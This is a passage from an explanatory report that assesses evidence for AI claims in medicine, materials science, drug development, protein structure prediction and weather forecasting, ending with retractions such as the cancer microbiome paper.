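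The main evidence for Watson for Oncology was how often it agreed with doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared its advice with a Bengaluru hospital's decisions on 638 breast cancers and reported 93% agreement. Two features of the study raised that figure. A treatment counted as agreement if Watson listed it as either recommended or worth considering. The doctors also took a second look only at the cases where they and Watson disagreed. A second look was reasonable, because they had made many of their decisions up to two years earlier and new treatments had appeared since. But reviewing only the disagreements was almost bound to raise agreement, which had been 73% before the review.

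Agreement was also much lower elsewhere. Ross and Swetlitz (2017), reporters at the health news site STAT, found that a Danish hospital had dropped the system after its doctors agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases. Their article, *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care. It's nowhere close*, attributed the poor fit abroad to recommendations based largely on the preferences of doctors at one wealthy New York hospital. Doctors in other countries complained that these didn't suit their patients or local practice. In 2018 the same reporters obtained internal IBM documents that described examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and attributed them to training on small numbers of invented patients.

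Even perfect agreement with the hospital's doctors would have been a strange selling point, because Watson would not have improved the quality of their decisions, though it might have saved some time. A disagreement could mean that either Watson or the doctors were wrong, and only a trial that followed patients could show which. IBM had sold the product for years without running one. It eventually withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm.

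Clinics struggled to use Google's retinopathy system, but its ability had been measured. Watson for Oncology was a more serious failure because its publicity was never backed by a good measurement of whether its advice was right. Its failure is still weak evidence about today's language models, which work completely differently.

### AMIE's first real patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language model system that interviews patients by text. It matched or exceeded primary care doctors in several studies with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital where Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO.

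Each patient had booked an urgent, non-emergency appointment about a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they chatted with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat by video link and could stop it. The doctor due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. Of 114 people who started, 100 completed the chat and 98 of those attended the appointment.

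The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 chats. Their criteria for stopping included a risk of harm to the patient, serious distress caused by the AI, and a request to stop. This result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be a lot for a busy clinic. Supervisors still clarified or corrected something in three chats, according to Brodeur and colleagues, including one in which AMIE placed a past operation in the future. In the version published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

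The most quotable result is that AMIE's list, which could have seven entries, included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis came first in 56% of cases and was among the first three in about three-quarters. The 90% can't be compared with the doctors' performance, because the study didn't report how often their own lists contained the final diagnosis.

The final diagnoses used to judge AMIE were also not fully independent of it. Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output established them from each patient's chart eight weeks later. But in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the chart mostly recorded the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, though Brodeur and colleagues still describe its accuracy in the 46 as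 high. The difference may be partly because untested complaints are easier to diagnose.

The same problem affects the comparison with doctors. Physicians who didn't know the source rated the diagnoses of AMIE and the clinic's doctors as similar in quality, and their treatment plans as similarly appropriate and safe. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had the patient's records and could examine the patient, while AMIE had no records and couldn't perform an examination, but many of the doctors also had AMIE's help.

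*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account, describes AMIE and the doctors as "on par". The researchers tested for a difference and found no significant one. This result is weaker than MASAI's because they set no margin that AMIE had to stay within, and with 98 patients they could easily have missed a modest difference.

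Doctors seemed to like the transcripts when they read them, and called the preparation helpful in 33 of 44 completed surveys. In another 16 surveys, the doctor had no chance to read the transcript, partly because staff had to send it by email. Patients' attitudes to AI also became more favourable after the chat. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients, and each needed a computer and had to be willing to take part.

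In its account, Google openly acknowledged the study's largest limitation, that without a comparison group it can't show whether AMIE improves care. Google's later post announcing the journal publication had a less careful headline, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), though "could" makes it defensible. In the March version of the study, the only evidence about these relationships came from interviews and surveys, in which doctors described quicker rapport and better-prepared patients.

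A randomised trial is meant to supply the missing comparison. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced one with Included Health, an American telemedicine company, subject to ethics approval. It will compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice among patients across the country. In July, the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) still described the trial as announced, and no results appear to have been published since. Google's August report on AMIE, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026), returned to simulation, describing video consultations with actors as patients.

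### Language models in doctors' hands

Most language models in medicine advise a doctor, so the result depends on how the doctor uses the advice. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with help. The trial compared Prof. Valmed, a language model system certified as a medical product, with ordinary search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the August preprint by Kremer and colleagues.

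| | With the AI | With ordinary search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct first diagnosis, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first diagnosis, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Diagnostic accuracy rose by half after doctors consulted the AI, but it rose just as much among doctors who searched in the usual way. The adjusted odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 0.99, where 1 means no difference between the groups. Without the control group, a press release could have truthfully reported the AI group's improvement as the study's result.

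The doctors with the AI made no more mistakes per case and finished in less than half the time, so Yesil Science is too harsh in concluding that the AI merely speeds up confident mistakes. Saving 112 seconds per difficult case helps a clinic with a long waiting list. The trial is still a reason not to sell the software as a way to catch missed diagnoses. The researchers also found signs that doctors relied on it too much, and the time saving could become harmful if doctors stopped checking the answers.

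In November 2025, Tsinghua University and its hospital introduced AI-TEC at an eye clinic in Beijing. This set of AI agents collects patients' histories, schedules examinations, supports diagnosis and arranges follow-up. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) reports the team's account, published in *Nature Medicine*. The system's AUROC for identifying eye diseases exceeded 0.93, but five months after its introduction, staff used the AI in only 41 of the month's 1,113 examinations, or just under 4%.

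Staff had to click through too many screens and enter data by hand. After the team simplified the interface, use of the AI rose sixfold in a month, but only to 259 of 1,126 eye examinations (23%). There was no control group, so other factors, such as renewed attention to the project, may also have contributed. A change in the AI's accuracy is unlikely to explain such a rapid rise. Uptake can improve much faster than accuracy, so when a deployment fails, it helps forecasters to know which was lacking.

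Accuracy had been a problem earlier because the system was trained on poor hospital photographs. It learned more from 1,426 sharp, correctly labelled images than from nearly 27,000 careless ones. The team needed better data to fix the model, and a simpler interface would only have spread its errors to more patients.

Public benchmarks give little warning of any of this. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 questions from six benchmarks that test language models on health queries from the public. Only 5.5% of the questions concerned managing a long-term illness, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Only 5.2% included laboratory results. Models may handle these topics well, but a high benchmark score doesn't show whether they do. AMIE's clinic study has a similar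 gap because it recruited people with a single new complaint and excluded mental health problems.

A larger deployment in Kenya had better results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI. A language model checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for advice, but this one ran automatically, which avoids much of the problem the Beijing clinic had. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI.

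MAI-DxO and AMIE still lack results like these, which come from routine care and include a comparison group. However, the reviewers judged written records, and clinicians may look more competent because the AI prompts them to write fuller notes. When Penda asked patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a trial would need many more patients, or sicker ones, to show whether fewer errors in the records lead to better health.

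## AI discoveries in materials, drugs, biology and weather

Chemists can test a predicted material in days, without the patients a drug trial needs, by mixing the ingredients, heating them and examining the product with X-rays. The three best-known disputes over AI-discovered materials were still long, mainly because a computer program may classify two crystals as the same material or as different ones when a chemist would do the opposite.

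### Google DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that Google DeepMind's GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". The press covered the claim very widely, according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*

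GNoME is a neural network that estimates the energy of a crystal. A compound tends to break up if a mixture of other compounds made of the same atoms has less energy. The lowest-energy compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and researchers count a compound on the hull as stable. The hull is only a rough guide to which materials exist. Diamond lies above it because graphite has less energy. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, cite an estimate that only about half of the materials chemists have reported making lie on the hull.

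*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind built the list. The team generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to pick the promising ones. They then calculated the energies of those picks with density functional theory (DFT), a standard method from quantum physics, and added the results to GNoME's training data. Over six rounds, the share of GNoME's picks that were also stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%. The 80% figure measures agreement with another calculation and did not require anyone to make the materials.

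The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with previously listed compounds, but only 381,000 remained stable once DeepMind also compared them with each other. The announcement doesn't explain the 800-year figure, but it says that computational methods had found 28,000 materials in the previous decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years and finding 381,000 would take 136. The figure therefore seems to be based on the rate of earlier computer predictions and the full 2.2 million crystals.

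Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, and Merchant and Cubuk took this experimental evidence to show that GNoME's predictions "accurately reflect reality". But nobody knows how many of its other predictions chemists had tried and failed to make, so the success rate can't be calculated. A better sign is that GNoME had found 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project, a public database, added after DeepMind's data cut-off in 2021. The predicted structure matched in 91% of those. However, the database lists calculated compounds as well as real ones, so this is only partly a test against experiment.

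Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, proposed that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. They found "scant evidence" in DeepMind's list of materials that were all three. About 11% of the list contains radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which have few practical uses as ingredients. They also drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 in DeepMind's public database, and all ten had a close counterpart among known crystal structures. The sample is small, however, and even if a quarter of the list were strikingly new, a random draw of ten would include none of those compounds about 6% of the time.

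DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and that it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) supports that description. Among 5,000 of the published entries, only 3.6% used a set of elements found together in any compound first recorded since 1980, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms. A new set of elements does not always make a new material. Some GNoME entries, for example, combine four or five rare earths, which are so alike chemically that swapping one for another often changes little.

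Cheetham and Seshadri considered the method sound and the proposed compositions credible. They objected most strongly to calling the entries materials, because DeepMind had not demonstrated a use for any of them. Headlines could defensibly have described the entries as 381,000 candidates for chemists to try.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

The atoms in a crystal sit in a repeating pattern of positions. In an ordered compound, each position in the pattern always holds the same element. In a disordered compound, two or more elements randomly occupy the same type of position, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed crystal of their chlorides.

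DFT needs a definite element in every position, and large databases normally use it to describe matter at absolute zero. Chemists make most of these compounds in a furnace, where heat favours random mixing. If two elements share a position equally, mixing at 1,000 °C lowers the free energy (the quantity that decides which arrangement is stable at a given temperature) by about

0.0862 meV/K × 1,273 K × ln 2 ≈ 76 meV per shared position

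where a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy. The ordered arrangement wins only if it saves more energy than that. When half of a compound's atoms sit in shared positions, the effect is 38 meV per atom, more than three times the typical difference between GNoME's energies and DFT's. More accurate imitation of DFT would not correct it, because the calculation leaves it out.

The ordered version often has a larger, less symmetrical repeating unit, so a program may list it as new even if chemists have known the disordered compound for decades. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) calls such predictions "ordered children" of "disordered parents" and warns that they inflate discovery rates. GNoME's list shows signs of this. One symmetry type makes up about 8% of known crystals but only 0.7% of GNoME's, while less symmetrical types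 are far more common in GNoME's list than among known crystals.

X-rays can often reveal the difference, because ordering adds peaks to the crystal's diffraction pattern. But if the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons, those peaks may be too faint to detect.

### Berkeley's robotic laboratory

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published on the day of DeepMind's announcement, reported that the A-Lab at Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and machine learning models identified the products from their X-ray patterns. If the target made up half of the product or less, software proposed another recipe. The team had chosen targets that the Materials Project's calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable, and had checked them against DeepMind's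 data. DeepMind's announcement cited the result as "more than 41 new materials".

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 41 A-Lab materials, plus two that the Berkeley team had made afterwards by regrinding and reheating samples. They concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, misidentified as the intended ordered versions. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better. They were impressed by the robots and the recipes, and mainly blamed the automated analysis of the X-ray data and the neglect of disorder in the predictions.

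Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, posted more data in December 2023 and argued that it confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve" (quoted in Chemistry World, 2024).

*Author Correction*, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published in *Nature*, removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. It reports that a manual reanalysis of the other 40 successes confirmed 36 and left four inconclusive. That makes 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, compared with the original 71%. The team also said that by "novel" it had meant new to its own prediction software, whether or not other chemists already knew the materials, and the original paper's title no longer contains the word.

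The correction and the critique may both be right. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, point out that the A-Lab team counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes. By that rule, a lab can make 36 targets without making anything new. In the original paper, the team described its targets as new to the lab, but it also wrote that 52 of the 58 had no known synthesis reports, and readers would have taken "novel" in the title to mean new to science.

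The claim that robots can make many inorganic compounds quickly with little human help held up better. By mid-2026 the A-Lab was working roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* A headline saying "robot lab makes dozens of compounds" would therefore have held up much better than one saying "robot lab discovers dozens of materials", even though both described the same 17 days of work.

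### Microsoft's MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with specified properties. In *Nature* in January 2025, Zeni and colleagues reported using it to generate candidates for a material that resists compression, then making one of them, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They acknowledged that the product was disordered. Its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, compared with a target of 200.

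Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data and identified the product as one of a family of compounds that chemists described in 1971. MatterGen had proposed two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, while the known compound has equal numbers. Juelsholt calculated that the sample was 57% chromium and 43% tantalum, closer to the known compound than to the proposed one. Microsoft's fit had assumed that the atoms didn't vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition.

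The database Microsoft used to check for novelty included the known compound, and the training data included three artificially ordered versions of it. Nobody had reported the exact two-to-one ratio before, but a slightly different ratio in a well-studied family is a small novelty at best. The known compound is also stiffer, at 181 gigapascals.

Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, so the paper contains no reply from the team. The team had tried to prevent this mistake. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that the MatterGen workflow already included a step for matching ordered predictions to disordered compounds. Juelsholt praises the team for discussing disorder openly and releasing its data, which made the reanalysis possible. The new estimate of the composition is uncertain because Microsoft did not describe its X-ray instrument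 in enough detail.

The criticism concerns one showcase compound and doesn't provide an error rate for MatterGen. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions, apart from some iron oxides that Microsoft had flagged as probably disordered. However, companies usually showcase their best example, so this failure is more worrying than one in a randomly chosen compound.

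### How often chemists can make a predicted material

Di Gianluca and colleagues ran the most informative test so far. They took 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each one by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Eight formed ordered compounds, though two had a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Chemists had already reported three of the eight, and two more were only partly new, which left three that were new by a strict standard.

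Ten other targets were disordered versions of the predicted structures. For three of them, X-rays couldn't rule out the predicted order, so there could be as many as 11 successes. Most of the remaining 16 separated into several compounds or gave patterns that the researchers couldn't identify.

They also describe earlier tests, including one by Gautier and colleagues on a single chemical family and one by Narayan and colleagues on sulfides and selenides. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues used machine learning to choose targets from the Materials Project, GNoME and a third database.

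| Test | Targets tested | Formed | New to science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | 0, by Leeman and colleagues' count |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The tests differ too much for an average to be meaningful. Gautier and colleagues worked with a well-understood family of compounds, and their purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of Di Gianluca and colleagues' successes. Prein and colleagues prepared 24 samples but couldn't test eight of them because they stuck to their crucibles. The single new compound made up only 3.3% of its sample.

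Most of these predictions come from conventional calculations, so the table doesn't measure AI's accuracy. But GNoME and MatterGen both depend on such calculations, and the databases often contradict each other. Di Gianluca and colleagues found 31 of their targets in more than one database, and 14 of those were predicted to be stable in one database and unstable in another.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that a compound can't exist. Only 37% of the A-Lab's 355 recipes produced their target, and Di Gianluca and colleagues tried only one general method. The success rates show how often a chemist can expect a reasonable first effort to work, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to work through a list of 381,000 compounds.

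Choosing targets more carefully would probably help. Di Gianluca and colleagues identified 11 targets that were unlikely to be disordered, lay below the hull in one particular database and had no predicted instability in their atomic vibrations. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group derived these criteria from the same 34 results, so the next batch will probably do worse than 8 out of 11. Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom led the A-Lab paper, tested another kind of filter, four machine learning models that predict whether chemists can make a compound. The models generally predicted success too often, partly because chemists rarely publish the failed attempts that the models would need to learn from.

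### AI-designed drugs in trials

A drug usually needs three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group. Many announcements about AI-designed drugs come before Phase 1 and are about how quickly the drug was designed.

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced that DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, would be the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They said they had found it in under 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1 because the results did not meet its criteria. The claim about speed may well have been true, but it was about drug discovery, which comes before the hardest tests for most drugs.

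The American company Recursion spent longer developing REC-994, a drug for a disorder in which malformed blood vessels can bleed into the brain. Recursion's analysis of cell images had suggested that this existing compound, which AI had not designed, might help. In 2024 the company reported that a Phase 2 trial of 62 patients had met its main goal of safety, and that brain scans showed an encouraging trend at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion stopped development in May 2025.

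Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has done better. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Xu and colleagues reported a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, again with safety as the main outcome. The amount of air patients could forcibly exhale rose by an average of 98.4 ml among the 18 who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml among the 17 on placebo.

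A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a difference of 119 ml, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 248 ml. Because that interval includes zero, chance could explain the result, especially since this was the best of three dosing schedules. The result had looked stronger in the company's November 2024 announcement, which gave the placebo group's decline as 62.3 ml. Rentosertib has passed a stage of testing that DSP-1181 never reached, but the trial was too short and too small to show that it slows the disease. No results from a larger trial appear to have been published by late 2026.

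The drug closest to a clear success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had beaten placebo in two Phase 3 trials. Whether this counts as a success for AI is debatable, because Schrödinger's method relies heavily on physical simulation and uses machine learning only to support it.

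In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted outcomes for AI-discovered molecules up to 2023. In Phase 1 trials, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. This fits the idea that AI helps chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but helps less with identifying which biological target a drug should act on to treat a disease.

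In mid-2026, Scientific American described the payoff from AI and automation as unproven for most of the industry. The Swiss company Roche said AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster, which is another claim about speed before the decisive trials.

### AlphaFold and the shape of proteins

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. In November 2020, after a blind test, the company called AlphaFold a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology.

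The test was CASP, a contest that independent scientists have run every two years since 1994. Organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Contestants receive only the sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them. Teams therefore can't tune their systems to the answers or choose proteins that suit those systems.

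The main score averages the share of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their measured positions. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, and CASP's organisers informally regard about 90 as comparable with experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Even with about 100 teams competing, that margin is far too large to be explained by luck.

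Biologists then used AlphaFold on a scale that few other AI systems in science have matched. DeepMind released the software in 2021 and by 2022 had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Laboratories now routinely use these predictions to interpret their own measurements. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) later compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Even the most confident predictions had errors about twice as large as the differences between two experimental structures of the same protein, and about 10% of them contained substantial errors. AlphaFold's predictions are rated confident for only 58% of the amino acids in human proteins. Many of the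 rest belong to flexible stretches that have no single shape to predict.

Calling AlphaFold a "solution" was accurate for the problem CASP posed, predicting the static shape of a typical protein. The word was too strong if readers took it to cover how proteins move, how they fold or which drugs will work on them. AlphaFold has not yet noticeably raised the success rate of Phase 2 trials, and better protein structures alone were never likely to.

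### Weather forecasts

Conventional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. Lam and colleagues at DeepMind trained one such model, GraphCast, on records from 1979 to 2017 (*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, 2023). It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, out to ten days.

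GraphCast predicted weather from 2018 more accurately than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. The ECMWF forecast was widely considered the world's best. GraphCast took less than a minute on one specialised chip, while the conventional forecast takes a supercomputer about an hour.

The ECMWF, which had good reason to find faults, checked such claims itself. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather, a similar model from Huawei, under conditions close to daily operation and found it about as accurate as the centre's own forecast. They also found that Pangu-Weather's maps were too smooth and that it underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones.

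The smoothness comes partly from how developers train and score the models. Suppose a storm will strike one of two towns with equal probability, bringing 40 mm of rain to one and none to the other. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and wrong by 40 mm in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 800. A forecast of 20 mm for both is always wrong by 20 mm, for an average of 400. Models trained to minimise squared error therefore learn to forecast an average of the possible outcomes, and part of GraphCast's advantage on such scores may come from this averaging. DeepMind's later GenCast instead produces many sharp alternative forecasts, and it did better than the ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

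In February 2025 the ECMWF began running its own AI model operationally alongside its conventional one. It reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a model based on GraphCast. This model uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of the service's conventional forecast, but its first version was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

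In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that the ECMWF's conventional model still forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. The AI models tended to predict values closer to those in their training data. Lives depend most on forecasts of these extremes, so a model's average accuracy over ordinary days can be misleading.

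AI weather models still depend on physics-based models. They are trained on past weather records in which a conventional model has filled the gaps between observations, and operational AI forecasts mostly start from an estimate of current conditions produced in the same way. Although the claim that AI beats the best weather forecast was largely right, it would have been wrong to say that AI replaces conventional forecasting.

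### Why these two claims held

AlphaFold and the weather models had plenty of reliable data to learn from, including about 170,000 measured protein structures for AlphaFold and decades of global weather records for the weather models. Brad Ringeisen, who directs a genomics institute in California, told Scientific American that a "highly curated" dataset allowed AlphaFold to work. Outsiders could also test the models on weather that had not yet happened and protein structures the developers had never seen.

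Plenty of data and quick feedback do not guarantee real-world performance. GNoME had hundreds of millions of calculations and received corrections after every round, but the corrections came from DFT, so they could not reveal DFT's own errors, such as ignoring disorder. Epic's sepsis alarm had a similar problem because its developers used billing codes to identify sepsis. In both cases, the answers used for training differed from what users cared about.

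A claim that takes years to test can still be true. Drug trials are slow, but they are among the strictest blind tests in any science, and the drug zasocitinib passed them. The delay matters because companies can make many announcements before the first results arrive. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a formal proof soon after someone writes it.

A blind test provides strong evidence about a system only once the scores are in. Around 100 teams entered CASP in 2020 with the same rules and public data, and nearly all fell far short of AlphaFold, so the fact that a team had entered was little reason to expect a good result. DeepMind waited for the scores before making its boldest claim for AlphaFold, but it announced GNoME's "new materials" before chemists had tried to make most of them.

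## Retractions, withdrawn papers and errors found by reanalysis

Other chemists concluded that none of the A-Lab's materials was new, but *Nature* corrected the paper instead of retracting it. A retracted paper usually stays online, with a notice that the journal no longer stands behind it. *Retractions of publications in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2025) quotes ethics guidelines under which journals should retract a paper when there is "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable", whether through error or fabrication.

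A retraction removes the published evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true, and another team may reach the same goal by a different method. Most claims that later prove disappointing are never retracted. A diagnostic model may score lower at a second hospital even though both measurements were correct, so the journal has no reason to retract the first result. Journals also can't retract company announcements that were never published as papers.

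### Cancer signatures in microbial DNA

In March 2020 Poore and colleagues published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) in *Nature*. They searched genetic data from 33 types of cancer for traces of bacteria and viruses, and reported that nearly every type had its own microbial signature. They also reported that most of their machine learning models recognised a cancer from its signature with 95% to 100% accuracy. This raised hopes of a blood test for cancer, and the study was key to the founding of a start-up, Micronoma. Other papers had cited the study 610 times when it was retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

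In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most of the reported microbes were not there. Nearly all the DNA in a tumour sample is human, so Poore's team had removed the fragments that matched the human genome and looked up the rest in a database of microbes. But the filtering missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments per sample. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts containing mislabelled human DNA, so the software counted human fragments as bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore's team had reported an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per sample, while the reanalysis found 36.

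A separate error explains how the models scored so well even on microbes with a count of zero. It is a clear example of leakage, and the virus *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp, shows how it happened:

1. In the raw data, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples contained no fragments of the virus, and one contained two. These counts could not help anyone tell one cancer from another.
2. Laboratories differ in how they process samples, so the team adjusted all the counts to remove those differences. This step, called normalisation, turned the zeros into decimals. It gave 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low.
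3. The model could now use a simple rule, that a value of 3.078874655 or less means adrenal cancer. The rule catches 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flags fewer than 0.5% of the other samples.
4. The normalised table covered all the samples, including any that the team later held back for testing. The test samples therefore carried the same artificial mark, and the rule appeared to work on them too.

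Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the code had gone wrong. They suspect that the normalisation was supervised, meaning that the software used information about each sample's group to preserve real biological differences. If this adjustment changes the zeros in one group to a slightly different value from those in another, the value identifies the group. This labelling would fail in a clinic, because a new patient has no diagnosis for the software to use.

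To confirm this explanation, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained no information. They then ran the original team's code on the normalised values. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the original models.

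The original team defended its conclusion in February 2024. *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* reported that models trained on raw counts predicted as well as those trained on normalised ones, and that cancer-specific signatures remained after human DNA was removed more thoroughly. Experts who reviewed the criticism and the reply for *Nature* confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction on 26 June 2024, more than four years after publication and 11 months after Gihawi and colleagues posted their critique online.

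The team had also pointed to other papers that verified or extended its findings. Agreement between papers is weak support if they share the same data, and more than a dozen later studies had reused the flawed counts. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who wrote one of those studies, reanalysed their data with an updated method, could not reproduce their results and withdrew their paper as well (*Retraction Note*).

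Rob Knight, who led the original study, said that the retraction was warranted but that the study's major conclusions are true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microbes may still prove useful for diagnosing some cancers. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, explains that contamination can determine the results from blood and tumour tissue, which contain very little microbial DNA, but matters less in stool, which contains a lot.

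### Brain scans and suicidal thoughts

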